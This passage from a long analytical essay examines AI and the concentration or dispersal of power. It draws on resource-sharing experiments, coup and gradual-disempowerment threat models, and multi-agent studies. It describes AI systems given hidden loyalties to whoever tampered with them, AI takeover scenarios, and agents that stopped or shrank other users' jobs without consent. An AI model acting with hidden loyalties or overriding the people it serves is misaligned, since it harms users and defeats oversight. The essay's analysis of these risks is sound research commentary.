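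The researchers compared the AI with three simple rules. The equal rule gave everyone a quarter of the pool, which let free riders benefit from what others returned. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what each player had returned in the previous round. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were permanently excluded. The mixed rule averaged the other two.

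To train the AI, the researchers recorded several hundred games and built virtual players that imitated the people in them. The AI then practised on these virtual players, learning to maximize the total that players kept over the whole game. In the first experiment, 160 new groups of people played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each manager.

| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still active at the end |
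|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | All four |
| Mixed rule | 30% | All four |
| Proportional rule | 60% | Never all four |
| AI | 65% | All four in more than half of these games |

Players earned about 150 percent more in total under the AI than under the proportional rule, the best of the three. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was just over 0.2 under the AI and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule.

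The AI had learned to be strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. When players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a larger offer. This resembles the mild first penalties in many of the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied.

The researchers then wrote a rule that people could understand, mixing the equal and proportional rules. The equal rule's weight was (R/200)^22, where R is the size of the pool. This weight falls from 1 when the pool is full to about 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the rule shares equally only when the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, it earned players about as much as the AI did, with less inequality. A retrained AI later earned somewhat more than the rule, but players thought the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. The comparison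 was a little unfair to the AI, because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told players only the AI's goal.

This is good evidence that an AI can discover a better way to share a resource, and that people can then apply the lesson without keeping the AI in charge. It is not evidence that an AI does better than people who govern themselves, because the players could not talk, vote, punish one another or make agreements, and the experiment had no comparison group that could. Koster and colleagues deliberately studied what a manager could do when people could not organize themselves in these ways.

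The game also removed most of the difficulties that give local users an advantage. The manager saw every contribution exactly, no player could take water at night, and nobody knew anything about the pool that the manager did not. The AI's goal was the players' total earnings, whereas Bali's planners in the 1970s wanted more rice for export.

### Factories and tax inspectors

There is little field evidence on whether AI centralizes or decentralizes decisions, and much of it concerns older software. *Predictive Analytics And the Changing Manufacturing Employment Relationship*, by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian, used census data on more than 25,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. Where factories made more use of predictive analytics, software that forecasts things like demand or breakdowns, headquarters delegated fewer decisions to local managers. Headquarters also tended to decide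 which data to collect. The Kenan Institute reports that the factories became more efficient as well.

This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction better than the retail figures do, because it measures who decides inside a company. But it is a correlation, and a company that already ran its factories from headquarters would have more reason to buy forecasting software. The evidence on more recent AI is weaker still. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cautions that reports of AI eliminating middle managers do not show that AI was the cause.

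A large experiment in Senegal gave a less favourable result for central selection. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report that tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and an algorithm chose the other half by scoring each taxpayer's risk. The algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion than the inspectors' and were less cost-effective. Senegal's tax data were poor and the algorithm was a simple scoring rule, so a modern system with better records might do much better. Brazil's satellite alerts worked well partly because cleared forest, unlike false accounts, is visible from above.

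The inspectors may have known things about local firms that were missing from the data. They may also have put less work into cases they had not chosen. They were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which suggests that local knowledge does not fully explain the difference. The tax authority still depended on inspectors' willingness to carry out the audits the algorithm chose.

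## 2023 to 2026: whether AI frees rulers from needing other people

Senegal's tax inspectors could skip audits that an algorithm had selected because the tax authority had nobody else to send. Rulers likewise need people to carry out far worse orders. They need guards for the prisoners and drivers for the trucks, and if enough people refuse, the order fails. Rulers also need people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives some bargaining power even to those who never receive an order. This limit on rulers, restraint through cooperation, weakens as AI becomes able to do the work.

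Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, distinguish two groups that rulers have depended on. The ruling coalition consists of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who can turn on the leader. The wider population supplies labour, soldiers and everyday obedience. AI could free a ruler from one group before the other. A president with loyal AI officials might still need taxpayers, while a government funded by taxes on AI companies might still need its generals.

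### How many refusals stop an order

Suppose an unlawful order takes 100 people to carry out, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If a single refusal is enough to stop it, the order succeeds only 0.6 percent of the time. If machines take over 90 of the posts and always obey, it succeeds 60 percent of the time.

But a ruler can usually replace a few people who refuse. If he can replace up to nine, the order succeeds 97 percent of the time even when people hold all 100 posts. AI can therefore weaken this check long before it does every job. A reserve of machines that can fill in for whoever refuses may be enough, much as strike-breakers weaken a union whose members all still have jobs.

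In practice, one person's refusal also affects whether others refuse. Unsure soldiers watch each other, so a few visible refusals can turn a whole unit. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a 2026 forum post, points out that political scientists model coups as coordination games for this reason. Copies of one AI model would behave even more alike. If they fill all 100 posts and have a 5 percent chance of refusing together, the order succeeds 95 percent of the time. The same uniformity would help if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, which is why some researchers want developers to build such refusals in.

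The post also argues that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, scattered veto points and professional norms, and that all of these depend on a usurper needing many people's help. That dependence is a problem for polycentric power, whose supporters rely on scattered veto points. A court can rule an order unlawful, but the ruling has little effect if the machines carrying out the order obey only the person who gave it.

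### A small group seizes power

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-enabled coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar in 2025. They examine AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

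One danger is that an institution's leader could have a workforce of AI systems loyal to that leader personally. Another is that somebody could give the systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that an army's software would serve whoever had tampered with it. A third is that a few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities that matter most for seizing power.

Competition between developers reduces the last danger, because a group with a lead of only a few months soon faces rivals with similar systems. It does much less against secret loyalties, because a company with one compromised model and many government customers would not need a lead over its rivals.

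In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, said that staging a coup, running Amazon and invading a country have all required the cooperation of many people, which has limited how extreme such projects could be. She expects AI to remove that limit. She said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level, so her argument is about systems that can do most or all human work.

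### The estimates of November 2026

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, a writer known on the forum LessWrong as nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

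The estimate applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that would put the risk from these worlds at about 12 percent. The estimate excludes worlds where alignment fails and AI systems themselves take control.

More than half of the 23 points involve a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government appear to account for about 8 of the 23 points. The writer gives this route a smaller share because a company's own government could notice its growing power and is strong enough to block it.

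This reasoning favours rival centres of power as a safeguard, because the check on the company comes from outside it and would survive even if the company had no human employees. The gap in resources is also still large. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output and no country earns more than a quarter. But the check works only if the government can judge for itself what the company is doing. It would be much weaker if the government relied on the company's own AI to monitor the company, and it would disappear if the two joined forces.

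The numbers rest almost entirely on judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs, as nonplus acknowledges, are also gut estimates. Such a model can make someone's opinions consistent without making them more accurate. For example, if a route to power has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole route has a 6 percent chance. If the chance for each step is 70 percent, the total rises to 24 percent. Few people could say with confidence which input is nearer the truth. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it depends on comparing obstacles that we can at least describe.

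### Institutions that stop serving people

In the second version of the argument, no one seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of it happens because these systems cannot run without people.

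Their example for the economy is coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money to spend because they work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. If AI does the work, most people lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces.

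States have needed workers, taxes and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made them more responsive to their citizens. States built schools because they needed educated workers, and had a reason to extend political rights when they needed motivated armies. Even tax collection relies mostly on voluntary compliance. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case in countries that depend on oil revenue.

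This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to those that don't, and young people stop training for work they expect machines to do. As companies grow richer, they can spend more on influencing law and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the process.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say, perhaps living on state payments while most economic activity serves other purposes. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and even food becomes hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

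In a scenario Hadshar described to Qureshi, elections continue, but a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone believes. Parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems that big technology companies run. Voters have no jobs, so they pick whoever offers the most generous payments.

Dividing power among many centres protects people much less against rulers who no longer need them than against a coup. If a thousand independent governments and companies each stop needing their people, the world is still polycentric, but they have all lost the same reason to treat people well. Moving elsewhere does not help much either, because governments and employers compete for people only while people are useful to them.

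### Does need explain why rulers serve people?

The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions served people more because they needed them than because of law or conscience. *The Hidden Great Levelling* (Irarrázaval, 2026) offers some indirect support. To judge what two centuries of unions and democracy changed, the share of the surplus (the income above what everyone needs to survive) that goes to the richest is a better measure than their share of all income. The richest 1 percent received an average of 18 percent of national income in 1820 and receive the same share today, but in 1820 most people were so poor that the rich could not have taken much more without starving them.

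Suppose 100 people each need 1 unit of income to live. If they earn 150 in total and the richest person gets 18 percent, or 27, that person has 26 of the 50 surplus units, or 52 percent. If total income grows to 1,000 and the richest person still gets 18 percent, that person has 179 of the 900 surplus units, or 20 percent. Real figures for 48 countries show a similar fall, from 53 percent in 1820 to 19 percent today.

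Taxes and state payments account for only about a tenth of the change. Most of it came from pre-tax earnings, and Irarrázaval suggests workers' rising bargaining power as one cause. If that is right, AI that destroys that power could reverse the gains. But Irarrázaval proposes bargaining power to explain the part of the change that taxes and state payments do not, and the study does not deal with AI.

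Other evidence suggests that being needed by rulers never reliably protected people. China's government depended on peasants to grow its grain in 1959 and still took so much of it that millions starved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states which relied on people have committed atrocities. They claim only that such states eventually fail if they do not meet basic needs, which is a weak limit and came too late for the famine's victims.

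People can also have protections that don't depend on rulers needing them. Most democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, though pensioners vote and have working children who would object if the payments stopped. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Countries that have strong courts and honest elections before AI brings in most of their revenue may keep them, at least for some time. But oil did not replace Norway's workers or police, as AI might, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

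*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism seems fair, because AI companies need customers, and customers who lose their wages buy less. Voters who lose their jobs may also demand limits on AI while their votes still count. The outcome depends on whether voters act before companies and governments can safely ignore them, and nobody has good evidence on how long that would take.

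### What autocrats have automated so far

AI's effects on political control have already had some years to appear. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The score covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. It rose in autocracies such as China and Russia and also in countries that had scored low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

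They regard AI as a major cause because it lets security forces quickly search messages, bank records and camera footage, and because falling prices have made it affordable for poorer governments. In 2021 only a few repressive states, with China in the lead, made much use of it. The explanation is plausible, but the scores cannot confirm it, because a government can cut off the internet or block a newspaper without AI, and politics in many of these countries changed for other reasons.

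A ruler who surveils the public still depends on the people who conduct the surveillance. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an article he wrote with the security researcher Bruce Schneier on whether AI could end that dependence. Capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator because a general who wins wars can also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore often chosen loyal but mediocre subordinates and accepted bad government as a result. AI could let them watch capable people more closely or do without them.

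China tried the first approach with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. This is a clear case of rulers still being restrained by their need for cooperation after automation, since the government still needed those officials. But officials who can defeat an unjust order can also defeat a corruption inquiry, as Indonesia's district forest officers could when they sold permits for illegal logging.

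There is less evidence that autocrats can replace their subordinates. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and noted with approval that nobody can arrest them. Such presenters also cannot protest on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 by holding up an anti-war sign during the news. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are mostly statements of intent. The offices that would have to introduce the agents employ many people whose jobs depend on the agents failing, and the experience with Zero Trust suggests that those people can cause long delays.

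### The engineers and the suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a dictator who automates his subordinates comes to depend on a smaller group, the engineers who build and maintain the systems. He cannot check their work, and they could delay a warning or hide a threat without his noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier compare these engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected emperors and later sold the throne. Russia's government already behaves as though it needs such people. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it exempted them from conscription and subsidized their mortgages.

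This is good evidence that rulers will still need some people for a while, but weaker evidence that anyone else will benefit. Soldiers restrain a ruler partly because they come from the same towns as the people they would have to shoot. A few hundred well-paid engineers may have no such ties. Roman emperors depended on the Praetorian Guard, but the Guard did not hand power to the public. Rulers' dependence on engineers could also be temporary. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run without human help, though Gunitsky doubts it.

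Most autocracies also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on those models would have lost them without warning.

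This gives Washington and a few companies a check on foreign rulers, and they then face fewer checks themselves. According to Stead and Hobbs, three companies control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Open-weight models make a ruler less dependent on a supplier's decisions, but he still needs chips to run them.

### Challengers with the same tools

People who oppose their governments can also use AI. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects citizens to use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise that few voters have. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely weakness is that a system that learns from what people say and do will learn less once they know that honesty is dangerous.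 Beijing had the same problem with harvest reports in 1959.

Joshi and Feldstein point to recent defeats of powerful leaders. In Hungary, journalists and activists exposed corruption and reached voters outside state-controlled media, which helped unseat the incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters who organized through social media forced their leaders from office.

These cases show that rulers with modern surveillance can still lose, but they provide little evidence about a ruler who no longer needs people. The protesters relied mainly on phones and social media, which are older than the AI in dispute, and all three governments still depended on human officials and police. The test would be a government that faced a crowd of the same size and could clear the streets without relying on people to do it.

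Equal access to AI may not mean equal power either. A thousand citizens with AI assistants can find out that a minister has lied, but a government with the same assistants may also have armed drones and control of the courts. Information gives people power when someone else, such as a voter, a judge or a police officer, can act on it. The optimistic case is therefore strongest in countries where independent institutions still work.

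### What canals and forests could lose

Local bodies that manage water and forests have had the same bargaining power on a small scale. Governments tolerated many of them partly because they did work that officials would otherwise have had to do. When permanent dams took over such work in Nepal, farmers at the top of the canal no longer needed workers from the tail end for repairs. Elinor Ostrom gave this as the reason for the poorer results on those canals.

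Sensors, motorized gates and AI could replace most of what a canal association does for the state, from measuring the flow to catching water thieves at night, whereas a concrete dam replaces only one kind of labour. The comparison is limited because later evidence on Nepal's dams was mixed, and farmers may keep cooperating for other reasons after they stop needing one another.

The cost of managing forests gives some idea of how much leverage a forest council has. In the Indian Himalayas, state forests cost about thirteen times as much per hectare as council forests in similar condition, so the state would have had to pay far more without the councils' cooperation. Automated monitoring would have to cut the state's costs by more than 90 percent to eliminate the councils' cost advantage entirely. Satellites already do part of the work cheaply in the Amazon, but someone still has to travel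 to the forest to stop the cutting.

Villages would keep other kinds of leverage. Residents can damage a gate or cut trees when nobody is near, so a hostile village can still do costly damage to a government that does not need its help. Cheap AI could also let a canal association check the ministry's figures itself. An Indigenous territory with full legal title keeps its rights whether or not it is useful to the state, although it still needs the state to remove armed intruders.

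Being useful did little to protect the Himalayan councils. In 2001 the state gave forest officials powers over all of them, even though they were doing its work for a small fraction of what it would have cost the state.

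## 2025 to 2026: experiments with many AI agents sharing resources

People made the decisions in the Himalayan councils, the Balinese subaks and the police forces around Chicago. If several canal associations let AI agents control their gates, the basin still has several decision-making centres, but findings about farmers may no longer apply. Researchers have begun to test groups of agents directly by giving them a scarce resource to share.

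### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. They used four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. It is too small for all their jobs.
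- Four programmers each need a correction added to shared software before a release, but only one or two machines can test the corrections.
- Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, which must move a routine appointment to fit each of them in.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request.

The coordinator did better than the teams in all four. In the group orders, it honoured the special request about twice as often. The table gives the other results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the percentage of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one.

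| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Larger teams shared the token budget badly, partly because most of their members did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a score based on total value can reward one centre for overriding another.

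Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge explains only some of the failures. In the harder clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but for 80 percent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed, some agent eventually had all the facts that made the case urgent. The agents often booked a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another and had only the clinic's shared notes. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5.

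The coordinator also had an easier job than a real government. It read every request in one place, nobody lied to it, and nobody used it to favour a friend. The experiment therefore tests how well an honest, well-informed single centre performs on average, but not how much damage a bad one would do.

### Repairing the teams with shared rules

In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three clearer instructions: never offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information even if it comes from another caller, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 teams, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. But they tested these instructions only on the teams, so the comparison does not show that a team beats a coordinator given the same instructions.

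Other settings needed different fixes. For the token budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen still did not. In the software release, Opus 5 agents needed no lead once they all knew the order of priority.

In the group orders, many agents paid before reading their messages. The special request had reached the paying agent in at least 94 percent of cases, but the agent had read it before paying in only 47 to 67 percent. When a check blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded. When those runs were simply repeated without the check, 46 percent succeeded. Letting only a lead agent pay did no better than repeating the runs.

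The original teams had many centres and few shared rules, so they were closer to fragmented than polycentric. Most of the repairs added rules and left each user with a separate agent, much as a Balinese water temple announces a planting date and leaves the farming to the subaks. However, the researchers wrote the rules after studying the failures. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organization can impose controls on its own agents but loses that power when those agents interact with other organizations' agents. On the open internet, nobody may be able to add the rule that a group needs.

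Agents can sometimes write useful rules themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulation in which five agents sharing a resource could propose rules and vote on them. Making their own rules raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when the resource was abundant, but brought no such gain when the resource could not support all five.

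Limits on a powerful member can matter as much as votes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment that Ostrom and colleagues had designed for people. In the experiment, one member can take far more from a shared pool than the others. With no limit on its harvest, a dominant agent running on GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 emptied the pool within two to four rounds. With a cap on each round's harvest, the pool lasted all twelve rounds with GPT-5 and more than three times as long with Llama.

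### One warning to fifty drivers

Another difficulty, besides coordination, is that agents running on the same model may make the same mistake at the same moment. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured how much harm this can do in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. In their game, 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 60 minutes, and if they all choose one road, each trip takes 100.

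When a daily message told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, they divided fairly evenly and the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road, which might become congested. About 96 percent of the agents then took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Hardly any did, and all ten groups were still in this pattern after 100 days.

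The agents ran on a small OpenAI model with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the warning still made traffic worse, but the average travel time stayed between 70 and 75 minutes. The warning added only about 3 minutes for agents running on a Claude model and 5 for those on a Gemini model. Newer models are not necessarily safer, though. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning.

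Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received the warning or only the previous day's travel times. Throughout the game, some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it. Of 100 agents in groups of the same size, 98 almost always avoided the recommended road. Variety among people is a plausible reason their groups stayed balanced, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. People also earned bonuses for fast trips, while the agents only had instructions.

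In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people gradually learned to take the empty road. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. The group average of 71 minutes doesn't show that anyone who had sent an agent would have done much worse than the people who drove themselves.

Giving the agents different information shortened the average trip, even though they all ran on the same model. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when all of them received only travel times, 95 minutes when all received the warning, and 65 minutes when 5 received the warning and 15 received travel times.

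### An idle server and nine private numbers

The same team found a related failure when the shared message was true and useful. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave nine agents one job each and one chance to send it to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. The status report still listed A as broken, but every agent also saw a record proving that A had just completed a job.

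The group could have finished eight jobs. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so the group finished about six and left B idle. Agents running on the fifth, a Gemini model, tended to choose B and finished about five. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74 percent probability, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

The researchers then put a number in each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

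| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The two sets of groups used the same numbers but distributed them differently. Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in both, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. When a group shared a number, all nine agents chose the same server, which was sometimes the small one. However, the remedy failed in half of the models. Crowding did no harm when A had room for every job or when there was time for a second attempt.

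Before A had been proved to work, Luna and Haiku agents that had only the basic instructions, or a reminder of them, never tried it in 1,152 decisions. This weakens the argument that many centres find good rules faster because they try different things. If a hundred centres use the same model, they may all skip the same experiment. When told that A might recover, up to 99 percent of Haiku agents tried it, which crowded it again.

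Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns each job to a server in turn. That would probably fix this problem, because the capacities are simple numbers and everyone agrees on the goal. They have not yet tested it.

### When more sophisticated agents do worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that the effect of more intelligent agents depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them, like cars looking for a charging station. The simplest agents chose at random. More sophisticated groups combined several language models, learned from results and, in one version, formed factions. When there was room for clearly more than half of the agents, the most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded the resource. When there was room for fewer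 than half, they overloaded it more often than the simplest agents did.

The comparison favours the simplest agents because Johnson matched their chance of trying for a place to the capacity. With two places for seven agents, each agent tries with a probability of two in seven, and more than two try about 32 percent of the time, which overloads the resource.

Only Johnson's simplest agents had the capacity built in, which gave them much of the answer. They also chose fully independently, while members of factions acted together. The result is therefore better evidence that independent choices help than that simple machines do.

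Johnson's agents ran on very small, old models such as GPT-2, which predicted the next number in a list. Mori and Johnson reported that larger models did worse still. But Chong, Khor and Ismady note in *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) that those groups had only three or four agents and differed in more than model size.

Chong and colleagues ran a game in which 11 agents each pick a side and those on the smaller side win. A single agent with a stronger model earned 0.11 points more per round than the others, but when six agents had that model, they earned 0.33 less. This was a pilot with at most three runs per setting, and the first figure could easily be due to chance. If the pattern holds, centres competing for scarce capacity have a selfish reason to avoid the most popular model. That reason doesn't apply to a canal association that only wants a good flood forecast.

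### Ten centres and one model

As calculated earlier, if ten independent centres each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. Now suppose they all rely on the same AI model. Let s be the chance that a flaw in the model makes all ten fail, and u the chance that a centre fails independently. Each centre's total risk stays at 10 percent if (1 − s) × (1 − u) = 0.9. The chance that all ten fail is s + (1 − s) × u^10, which is almost exactly s.

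In an intermediate case, about half of each centre's risk comes from the model, so s is 5 percent and u is about 5.3 percent. The table compares this with other cases. As before, harm grows with the square of the share of centres that fail, and total failure counts as 1.

| Risk that comes from the shared model | All ten fail | All ten fail at least once in ten decisions | At least one fails | Expected harm |
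|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 65% | 0.019 |
| About a tenth | 1% | 10% | 62% | 0.026 |
| About half | 5% | 40% | 45% | 0.057 |
| All | 10% | 65% | 10% | 0.100 |

The average loss is the same in every row. In the intermediate case, the ten centres keep about half of their advantage over a single centre in expected harm, but they lose nearly all their protection against total ruin. A tenth of the risk is enough to raise the chance of ruin from one in ten billion to one in a hundred.

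A shared model might still be worth having if it is much more reliable. When all the risk is shared, expected harm equals the chance that the model fails. The model would do less harm than ten independent centres only if it failed less than 1.9 percent of the time, which is under a fifth as often as a separate centre. People can check for a failure rate that low in daily weather forecasts, but hardly in decisions made once a decade.

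### Models from different companies

Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A group of k models with an average error correlation of φ (phi) carries as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent models. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

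If ten centres, each with a 10 percent failure rate, had the same correlation, their expected harm would be about 0.051, nearly as high as in the intermediate case. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different ones. Some of the questions had no clear answer, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human judges. Even on questions where at least 80 percent of the judges agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

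*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

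Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. This figure probably overstates the problem. On yes-or-no questions, two forecasters who always answered close to 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low when the answer was yes and too high when it was no. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any such measurement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, though the test could have missed a small effect.

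Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them were surely unsuited to the job, and human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them, but the rest did not get 20 independent assessments.

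### Many owners and many judgements

Ten canal associations may each have their own charter and elected board, yet all use the same model to decide when to open the gates. Separate ownership still protects people against abuse, unless someone can tamper with the shared model, but it does little to contain an unintentional error in that model.

A single owner can also get independent judgements. A water authority could run a different model on each canal, or give copies of one model different information, as in the server experiment. That would keep some mistakes from spreading, but the authority could end the arrangement at any time, and the villages would be no safer from the authority itself.

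Variety is not always useful, either. Neighbouring farmers in Bali gained by planting on the same date, because this starved the pests. The road and server games reward agents for choosing differently, so shared judgement does the most harm there.

These experiments provide little evidence about how well human institutions work. The subaks had centuries to adjust their rules, while most agent groups had minutes or a few dozen rounds. The agents on the two roads could not talk, punish anyone, leave or form alliances, and they remembered only five days. The results also changed with the model, the reasoning setting and sometimes a single sentence, so they may not hold for next year's models.

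These results are more informative about what could happen when existing institutions hand over their decisions to AI. The human groups stayed balanced across the two roads without an authority directing them, but groups of similar agents often did not. An association that replaces its gatekeeper with the same AI its neighbours use may lose some of the variety found in human groups. Ezaki and colleagues have not yet tested groups that combine different models. Such tests would show how much of that variety an association could recover by choosing another supplier.

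## 2025 to 2026: the right to leave and the size at which a centre stays accountable

Being able to switch suppliers can also protect an association from being cheated, but only if losing the association's business would matter to the supplier. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues modelled when a centre has reason to care about losing a member. In their model, members hand their decisions to the centre and share its fixed costs. A larger group lowers each member's share of those costs, but it also makes each member matter less to the centre.

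### The smallest and largest workable groups

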